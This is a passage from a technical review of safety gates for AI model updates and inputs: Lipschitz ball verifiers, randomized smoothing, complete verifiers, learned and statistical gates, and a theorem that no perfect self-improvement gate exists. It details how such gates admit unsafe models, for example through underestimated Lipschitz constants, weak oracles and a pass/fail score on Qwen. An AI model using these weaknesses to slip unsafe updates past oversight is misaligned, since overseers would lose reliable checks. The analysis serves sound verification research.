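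The table shows the effect on coverage in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to reduce the allowances.

| Network | l2 radius | Real-number test | Corrected for rounding | Corrected, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
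| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-ByClass networks have the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. The allowance grows with the norm of the input vector, which is about 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass.

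The corrected test rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it takes a few milliseconds per input. Murray also sped up Gram iteration by running it in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proved bound on the rounding error, which reduced the CIFAR-10 calculation to about 20 seconds. The correction does not reduce coverage in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the test certifies nothing. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory but not the Python program that implements it. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks, not larger designs such as LipNeXt, and the theory does not cover some shortcuts used in specialised chips.

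A parameter ball needs the same kind of allowance, for rounding in the run that measured the margin and in the updated network. Developers should also round L up and the margin and radius down. The allowance is probably tiny for a small controller simulated in 64-bit arithmetic, but it could be much larger for Scrivens's Qwen experiment, which ran in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits.

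### Does the oracle measure what matters, and did the centre pass?

A parameter ball's guarantee is only as good as its oracle, so an auditor should read the oracle's code as carefully as the proof.

If Scrivens's robot simulation checks for collisions only at its 0.02-second steps, a robot moving at 5 units per second travels 0.1 units between checks and can come up to 0.05 units closer to an obstacle than the oracle records. This error is harmless for the first controller, which has a margin of 0.326, but the last ball in the obstacle-task chain had a margin of only 0.050.

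The oracle and the margin should also use the same scenarios. Scrivens measured the margin over 100 start-target pairs, but describes the oracle as running 15 trials that use those pairs. If the soundness tests ran only 15 trials per controller, a controller that fails in one of the other 85 scenarios could have counted as safe.

The proof also assumes that the centre is safe by the margin m. Scrivens's published algorithm for ball chaining checks every new centre but does not specify what to do when one fails. The safe response is to return to the previous centre.

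### How much can sampling show?

The 1.5% limit on the failure rate inside the robot's ball follows from all 200 samples being safe. If the true failure rate were 1.5%, the probability that 200 independent samples would all be safe is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. For n samples without a failure, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

| Samples, all safe | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
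|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

No row reaches zero. The limit also applies only to updates drawn in the same way as the samples, and an optimiser does not choose its updates at random. Suppose a controller with 240 parameters becomes unsafe only if it moves at least half the radius in one particular direction. Fewer than one in a million billion random points in the ball lie that far in this direction, so 200 samples would almost certainly miss the unsafe region. A training method that pushes in that direction could reach it in a few steps.

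Scrivens's results suggest that the sampling test has little power to detect an L that is too small. Scrivens repeated the test with safety factors from 1 to 4 and found no unsafe controllers at any setting. A factor of 1 uses the largest sampled slope as L, which is almost certainly too small. Since the test passed even at that setting, passing it is weak evidence that a factor of 2.5 is enough.

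A better test is to search the ball for an unsafe controller, starting at the centre and moving in the direction in which the margin falls fastest. Finding one would refute the claim. Scrivens lists the lack of any such adversarial analysis among the limitations of the experiments.

### False acceptances among obstacles

In one of Scrivens's experiments, the number of false acceptances was not zero. Scrivens repeated ball chaining on Reacher, the simulated arm, with two circular obstacles added to the workspace. There were five runs, each with a different random seed and 400 checks, and in one run the verifier accepted six unsafe controllers.

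If L, the margin and the oracle's verdicts are all correct, a ball verifier cannot accept an unsafe controller. Six false acceptances therefore mean that at least one of the three was wrong. The error is most likely in L, which Scrivens re-estimated from samples for every ball. Even in a run without false acceptances, the L implied by the margin and radius fell from 0.71 for the third ball to 0.15 for the fourth, although the fourth centre lay inside the third ball. That is a 4.7-fold difference between neighbouring points, which exceeds the safety factor of 2.5.

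The margins left little room for such errors. They fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over the ten balls in that run, as the arm learned to pass closer to the obstacles.

There may have been a seventh false acceptance. Scrivens reports an average of 1.4 per run with a standard deviation of 2.6, but six in one run and none in the other four would average 1.2. The only five counts that fit both figures are 6, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which would mean that two runs had false acceptances.

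The reported error rate of 0.35% divides the false acceptances by all 400 checks, whereas δ divides them by the number of unsafe proposals, which could be far smaller. If the search kept every proposal inside the ball, as it did in the single-ball experiment, the verifier accepted everything, and δ in the failed run was 100%. Scrivens's summary table nevertheless gives ball chaining a δ of 0.

### GPT-2 and the capped radius

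In another experiment, Scrivens put a ball around GPT-2, a small language model, after fine-tuning 147,456 adapter parameters. The safety measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The fine-tuned model scored 16.3, and any model below 32.6 counted as safe, so the margin was 16.31. This oracle measures competence, so a model that writes harmful text fluently would pass it.

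Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied it by a safety factor of 5, which gave 0.168. The certified radius should then be 16.31/0.168, or about 97. Scrivens instead capped it at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector. All 50 models sampled inside the capped ball were safe, and 8 of the 100 sampled outside it were unsafe.

The distances to those eight models could refute the estimate of L. If L = 0.168 were valid out to a distance of 97, every model closer than that would be safe. Scrivens doesn't give the distances, and says only that all eight models lay beyond 1.5 times the capped radius, or about 3.8. If one of them lay at 5.06, twice the capped radius, perplexity would have risen by at least 16.31 over that distance. That is a slope of at least 3.2, or 19 times the claimed L. An auditor should therefore ask for the distances.

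The capped ball could still be safe even if the estimate of L is too low. A model within 2.53 of the centre stays safe as long as perplexity rises by less than 6.4 per unit of distance, which is 38 times the estimated L. The cap is therefore a large but unproven extra safety factor.

With this many parameters, the estimate of L needs an extra factor. If perplexity were linear in the parameters, an L estimated from 100 random directions would be about 28 times too small, even after multiplying by 5. The cap would cover that error, but perplexity is not linear, so the true error could be larger.

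The measurements inside the ball mainly show that random changes hardly affect perplexity. The lowest margin was 16.26, close to the original 16.31. Perplexity therefore changed by only 0.05, while the Lipschitz bound allows a change of up to 0.42 at the edge of the ball. Scrivens concludes that the bound is tight there, but the measurements would have to nearly reach the bound to show that.

The reported true-positive rate of 35.2% depends on how many models Scrivens chose to sample. The sample had 50 safe models inside the ball and 92 outside, and 50/142 is 35.2%. If Scrivens had sampled 1,000 models outside the ball, with the same failure rate, the figure would have been about 5%.

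### Qwen and the pass/fail score

In the largest experiment, Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. While the model stayed inside the current ball, the verifier accepted each step without further checks. When a step left the ball, the oracle tested the model on a set of adversarial prompts. Scrivens ran the experiment twice, with a different set of prompts each time.

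| | 10 prompts | 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted by the ball | 158 | 151 |
| Steps sent to the oracle | 42 | 49 |
| Steps the oracle rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Final score | 1.0 (safe) | 0.98 (unsafe) |

Scrivens reports no detected safety violations in the first run, but the oracle never checked the 158 steps that the ball accepted. It did not check the 151 accepted steps in the second run either, which saved 7,550 prompt evaluations (151 × 50), so neither run measured the false acceptance rate. The stricter oracle in the second run rejected 20 of the 49 steps it checked, so some of the 151 unchecked steps were probably unsafe too.

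The final model in the second run failed the oracle, and there are three ways this could have happened:

- The model was inside a ball whose centre had passed, which would make it a false acceptance.
- It was inside a ball whose centre had failed, so the proof did not apply.
- It was outside the ball, and training kept it even though the oracle rejected it.

In each case the gate let in an unsafe model. Scrivens nevertheless calls the guarantee "oracle-invariant" because the ball accepted a similar share of steps in both runs. That similarity is a warning sign, because a stricter oracle usually leaves a smaller margin, which should make a correctly built ball shrink and accept fewer steps.

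The ball did not shrink, because Scrivens used a margin of 1.0 and a total Lipschitz constant of 90.59, which gives a radius of 0.011. A score of 1.0 means the model passed every prompt, so a margin of 1.0 is the distance to a score of zero. Even with a valid Lipschitz constant, this ball would guarantee only that the model passes at least one prompt. With 50 prompts, a single failure lowers the score to 0.98, which counts as unsafe. The margin is therefore at most 0.02 and the radius at most 0.00022, one-fiftieth of the value used.

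Reducing the radius would not be enough, because no finite L bounds the score's slope. The score stays constant while the parameters change, then drops by 0.02 as soon as one answer goes from pass to fail, and that drop can happen over an arbitrarily small distance. If 90.59 instead bounds the slope of something smooth, such as the scores the model gives to possible next words, the margin has to be in those units too.

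If the model always chooses the highest-scoring next token (roughly, a word), a developer could build a suitable margin from the token scores. The developer measures the chosen token's lead over the runner-up at every step of every safe answer and uses the smallest lead as the margin. Every answer stays exactly the same inside a ball built from that margin and a valid L. But long answers are likely to contain a near-tie somewhere, which would make the ball tiny.

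### Do formal guarantees only move the problem?

Changing the prompts turned an apparently safe training run into one with 20 rejections, although the verifier worked in the same way. This illustrates a wider dispute about formal guarantees for AI. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, criticises proposals that combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Even with a proof, someone still has to show that the model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong, though the talk supports formal verification as one method among several.

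Two of the talk's technical objections are now weaker. Hatfield-Dodds said that even models with a few billion parameters are far too large for formal tools. LipNeXt, with about two billion parameters, now has certified predictions, but it was designed for certification, and stability is a much simpler property than safety. Hatfield-Dodds also dismissed proofs that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. Murray's corrected test answers this objection for small networks.

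The main objection still stands, but defenders of formal guarantees reply that a world model need not be exact if it errs on the safe side. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can support a guarantee without predicting the temperature. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written specification at least lets outsiders inspect them. They also limit their claim to well-understood fields, such as electricity grids, and accept that formally specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable.

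Both sides are partly right about ball verifiers. In the frozen-lake experiment of Anisimov and colleagues, the specification lists every dangerous position, so there is little difficulty in deciding what counts as safe. For the language models, that decision is the hard part, and a ball doesn't help with it. But because the specification is explicit, anyone can see that ten prompts are too few.

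The two sides also disagree about monitoring. Defenders propose watching a system in use and switching to a simpler, trusted controller when its surroundings no longer match the model. One critic objects that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee for a parameter ball covers only the listed scenarios, and a monitor can stop the robot when it meets an unlisted one.

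## Choosing between a ball and other acceptance tests

Even with a valid L, a ball verifier may be the wrong choice. Other tests accept more good cases or larger changes, but they usually need more computation or carry a small risk of error.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a prediction without the network's Lipschitz constant. It adds normally distributed random noise to each of many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the class it predicts most often. The developer chooses the standard deviation s of the noise.

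Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies of a photograph would get the label "cat". Moving the photograph by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, but the old and new clouds overlap, so p can change only so fast. Let z(p) be the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For example, z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.99) = 2.33. In the worst case, the move lowers z(p) by d/s. "Cat" keeps its majority while z(p) is positive, so the certified l2 radius is

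r = s × z(p).

Smoothing is therefore a kind of ball verifier, with margin z(p) and a Lipschitz constant of 1/s that holds for any network. Only the margin is uncertain, because the developer has to estimate p from a finite number of votes. The certificate also covers only the majority vote, so the developer has to deploy the vote instead of the original network.

The table shows the radius when all votes agree, s is 0.5 and the chance of overestimating p is at most 0.1%.

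| Votes | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

Hu and colleagues report that smoothing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%. They consider this too high for security-critical uses that need an absolute guarantee, and add that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. When the votes on all copies agree, however, doubling the number of copies cuts the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius, and tripling it cuts the chance to one in a billion. Smoothing can therefore make the error rate tiny with a practical number of copies, but it cannot eliminate error entirely.

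The larger drawback of smoothing is the voting, which needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, while a network with a known L needs one. Most researchers have therefore tested smoothing on at most 1,000 images, so the accuracy they report is uncertain by up to about three percentage points.

In return, smoothing works with any base network. Hu and colleagues describe weak ImageNet results as the main criticism of Lipschitz-based certification. Their own network, LipNeXt, certifies 22.4% of ImageNet test images at an l2 radius of 1, a common radius in smoothing research. A developer considering smoothing should compare its certified accuracy at that radius with this figure.

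### Complete verifiers

A complete verifier decides every case. It writes the network and the allowed changes as a system of constraints and passes them to a solver, which returns either a proof that the prediction stays the same or an altered input that changes it.

In a ReLU network, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the solver fixes the state of every unit, the network is linear and verification is straightforward. But every unit whose state can vary within the ball doubles the number of possible cases, so 40 such units can produce about a trillion cases. Solvers can often rule out many cases at once, but Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete, and conclude that complete verification is too slow for real-time use on networks of any interesting size.

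A complete verifier can also find the exact radius by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. If the radius is between 0 and 1, ten runs locate it to within 0.001.

Running faster tests first can leave few inputs for a complete verifier. BRONet-M classified 811 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly. At radius 36/255, the ball verifier certified 699 of these, and attacks changed the prediction on another 50. A complete verifier that could handle such a large network would need to run on only the remaining 62.

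### Learned gates

For updates, the obvious alternative is a learned gate. Scrivens tested 18 of them on the 240-parameter robot controller.

Three of the gates ran for 500 steps. The fixed network described earlier accepted 42% of good updates and 37% of bad ones. The retrained network accepted 1% of good updates and 2% of bad ones. The third gate, which combined a learned boundary with a control barrier function (a limit on how quickly a system may approach danger), accepted 5% of good updates and 9% of bad ones. The last two gates therefore did worse than accepting updates at random.

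The other 15 gates were classifiers trained on 1,000 labelled updates. Scrivens trained five kinds, including a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method, on each of three inputs, which were 13 numbers summarizing each controller, all 240 parameters, or both. Their total true-positive rates were only 1.04 to 1.54 times their total false acceptance rates, where random acceptance would give a ratio of 1. A deep network classified every training example correctly but had a ratio of about 1.25 on new updates.

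Scrivens counts all 18 gates as failures. The retrained network soon rejected every update, and the other 17 gates' false acceptance rates did not fall fast enough to have a finite sum. But the sum is infinite for any gate with a constant false acceptance rate above zero, however accurate it is. A more useful test would raise each gate's threshold until false acceptances were rare, then measure how many good updates still passed. The results show that these gates learned little from their examples, not that every learned gate must perform badly.

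In another experiment, Scrivens generated artificial updates with 50 parameters, using one normal distribution for good updates and another for bad ones. With the means two standard deviations apart, the best classifier accepted 86.4% of good updates and 18.5% of bad ones. Over 500 steps with a total risk of 1, the theoretical limit for classifiers is 95 acceptances if a good update arrives at every step. Scrivens compares this with 500 for the ball, but no sound ball verifier could reach 500 on these data because the two distributions overlap everywhere, so every ball would contain bad updates.

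### Gates from safe reinforcement learning

Scrivens also compared the ball with three gates modelled on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error within safety limits. The first follows constrained policy optimization (CPO), which keeps an estimated cost below a limit. The second limits the growth of a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far a system is from a stable state. The third, a safety shield, rejects updates that violate a constraint.

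The comparison ran for 200 steps. With partial simulation, the gates tested only a sample of each controller's behaviour. The CPO gate, for example, used five runs of 100 time steps, while the robot's oracle used 15 runs of 200. The table gives the published totals.

| Gate | Partial simulation: total δ | Partial simulation: total TPR | Full oracle: total δ | Full oracle: total TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
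| CPO | 17 | 49 | 0 | 37 |
| Lyapunov | 34 | 108 | 52 | 37 |
| Safety shield | 54 | 146 | 0 | 78 |
| Ball, update scale matched | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball, row without a label | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The last row cannot come from the same 200 steps, because a true-positive rate is at most 1 and the total could not exceed 200. It matches the separate run in which the ball accepted 500 updates at σ = 0.00033. An appendix gives σ = 0.01 for the 200-step comparison, which explains why the ball accepted nothing at the scale used for the other gates.

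With full oracle access, the CPO gate and the shield also had no false acceptances, and they did accept safe updates. As Scrivens points out, they achieved this by effectively running the oracle, which takes much more computation than a distance check. (The totals of 37 and 78 may be counts of accepted updates. A shield that uses the full oracle should accept every safe update, which would make its total true-positive rate 200.)

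In the theory paper, Scrivens describes both kinds of gate as receiving updates from the same distribution. In the experiments, however, the ball's 500 acceptances came from updates with a scale 30 times smaller.

A smaller change to the parameters can usually achieve less. None of the 500 accepted updates moved the controller by more than 0.0073, while a typical update at σ = 0.01 moves it by 0.155. About 19% of these larger updates are safe, so an oracle that takes 410 milliseconds per check would find a safe one every 2.2 seconds on average. If each of the 300 samples for the ball's Lipschitz constant took a full oracle run, the oracle could have found about 57 safe updates in the same time.

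### Gates that use statistical evidence

The robot's oracle always returns the same verdict on the same controller, but training results usually vary from run to run, so a developer can only estimate whether a change helps. A statistical gate accepts a change when a test shows that the chance of error is small enough. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls its version a Statistical Gödel Machine, after a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite is an improvement.

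The gate trains the current and proposed versions n times each, in pairs that share a random seed, and records the difference in score for each pair. If every difference lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality (a limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one) gives a lower bound on the true average gain:

average measured gain − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δₜ) / (2n)).

The gate accepts the change if this bound is above zero, so its chance of accepting a harmful change in test t is at most δₜ.

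#### Spending a risk budget

The chances of error add up over many tests, so the developer sets a total risk budget and divides it among them. The shares can be equal or shrink over time. Wu and colleagues start from a harmonic schedule, in which test t gets a share proportional to 1/t. With a budget of 10% and six tests, the first gets 4.1% and the sixth 0.7%. With this schedule, the developer has to fix the number of tests in advance, because the sum of 1/t grows without limit.

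The refined schedule uses the risk budget only on proposals that pass a quick screening and go on to a full test. One trial added an artificial gain of four percentage points to every full test. The refined schedule gave the first full test 4.1% of risk and accepted the change. With the plain schedule, the first full test came in round three, when only 1.4% was available, and the gate accepted nothing. Part of this difference was luck, because the screening happened to pass a proposal in round one only in the refined run.

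On CIFAR-100, the gate accepted one change in ten rounds, which raised average accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 pairs of training runs. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, one proposal gained 2.9 points in four pairs of short runs but lost 4.0 points in 12 pairs of longer runs, so the gate rejected it. These two full tests took 60 and 24 training runs, far more computation than measuring a distance.

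#### Two weaknesses in the published gate

The limits a and b have to cover every possible difference. In a simulated lunar landing task, Wu and colleagues set the limit at 600 points, but the differences reached 1,345. The limit for CIFAR-100 was apparently one percentage point, although the average gain was 5.51 points. If differences can be as large as 100 points in either direction, certifying this gain with Hoeffding's inequality takes more than 1,500 pairs.

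The published bounds make sense only if the test capped larger differences at the limit, and capping can hide serious losses. Suppose a change gains 1 point in 90% of runs and loses 40 points in the rest. It lowers accuracy by 3.1 points on average, but with every difference capped at 1 point in either direction, it appears to gain 0.8. The lunar landing result is probably still right, because all 19 pairs improved.

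The default gate keeps a running total of evidence and accepts a proposed change when the total passes a threshold. The algorithm as printed carries this total over from one proposal to the next. After a real improvement has pushed the total far above the threshold, the gate can accept a harmful proposal before enough evidence against it has built up. A developer can fix this by resetting the total for each proposal and giving each one its own share of the risk budget.

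#### Using a statistical gate for safety

A statistical gate can test safety if the score is a failure rate. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance of ever accepting an update that fails in more than 1% of trials. For a single update, 299 independent trials without a failure are enough. If the developer divides the 5% equally among 1,000 updates, each update needs 986 such trials. With a million updates, each needs 1,673.

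The number of trials per update grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, and an update that never fails always passes. The ceiling on classifiers assumes a fixed amount of evidence per update, so it does not apply to this gate, which uses more evidence as the risk allowance shrinks. But the gate can still accept updates with failure rates of up to 1%, and no finite number of trials can bring this to zero.

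### A limit on every automatic gate

The robot's oracle is sound and complete by its own definition of safety because every simulation ends after a fixed number of steps. But programs in general may run forever. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement to a program and reject everything else.

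The proof uses a simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program scores 0 and someone claims to have a perfect gate. A new program can then run that gate on the proposal to install the new program itself, and do the opposite of what the verdict implies:

- If the gate accepts, the new program outputs 0. The gate has accepted a program that is not an improvement.
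- If the gate rejects, the new program outputs 1. The gate has rejected a real improvement.

The gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this. Moser and colleagues also give a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

Making the gate random does not avoid the problem. If a random gate had at most a one-in-three chance of error on every proposal, a slower program could work through all its possible coin tosses and choose the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes a proposal it misjudges harder to find, but one still exists. The theorem does not cover gates that consult a person.

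#### What a time limit restores

A perfect gate becomes possible if we change the score to include a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The gate can then run each proposal for T steps and check whether it outputs 1. The self-referential program no longer makes the gate fail, because it needs more than T steps to run the gate and therefore scores 0.

The new score can still be misleading. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. The first program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

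The theorem allows sound gates that miss some improvements, such as a ball verifier. The ball rejects safe robot controllers because the margin and L alone do not show that they are safe. The theorem does not explain these rejections, since the oracle can recognize all of these controllers.

### Which test to use

Whether a ball is practical for testing updates depends on how large the updates are. A developer whose typical update is much longer than the ball's radius has to shrink the updates, aim them along less sensitive directions or use another test.

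The number of checks also matters, because a ball saves computation only when building it takes less computation than the oracle checks it replaces. Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be good enough when there are about 100 updates or fewer and the risk budget is generous.

| Situation | Suitable test | False acceptances | Computation per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that need an immediate answer, from a network trained for certification | Ball around the input | None, if L is valid and the test allows for rounding | One network run |
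| Inputs to an existing network, where a tiny risk is acceptable | Randomized smoothing | At most a chosen rate, such as 0.1% | Thousands of network runs or more |
| Inputs to a small ReLU network, with time to spare | Complete verifier | None, if the solver is sound | Can grow exponentially with network size |
| Many small updates near a known safe network | Ball around the parameters | None, if L is valid | One distance check, after building the ball |
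| Updates too large for a ball, with an affordable oracle | Oracle on every update | None, by the oracle's definition of safety | One full simulation |
| Updates with results that vary between runs, where a small risk is acceptable | Statistical gate | At most a chosen total risk | Dozens to thousands of runs |
| A few updates whose errors are easy to reverse | Learned gate | A rate measured on new examples | Very little, after training |

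A developer can also combine a ball with an oracle by sending the oracle only the updates that the ball rejects. If L is valid, this accepts every safe update and no unsafe ones. A ball that accepts 55% of updates would avoid 55% of the oracle checks, but one that accepts almost none would save few checks and add the work of building it.
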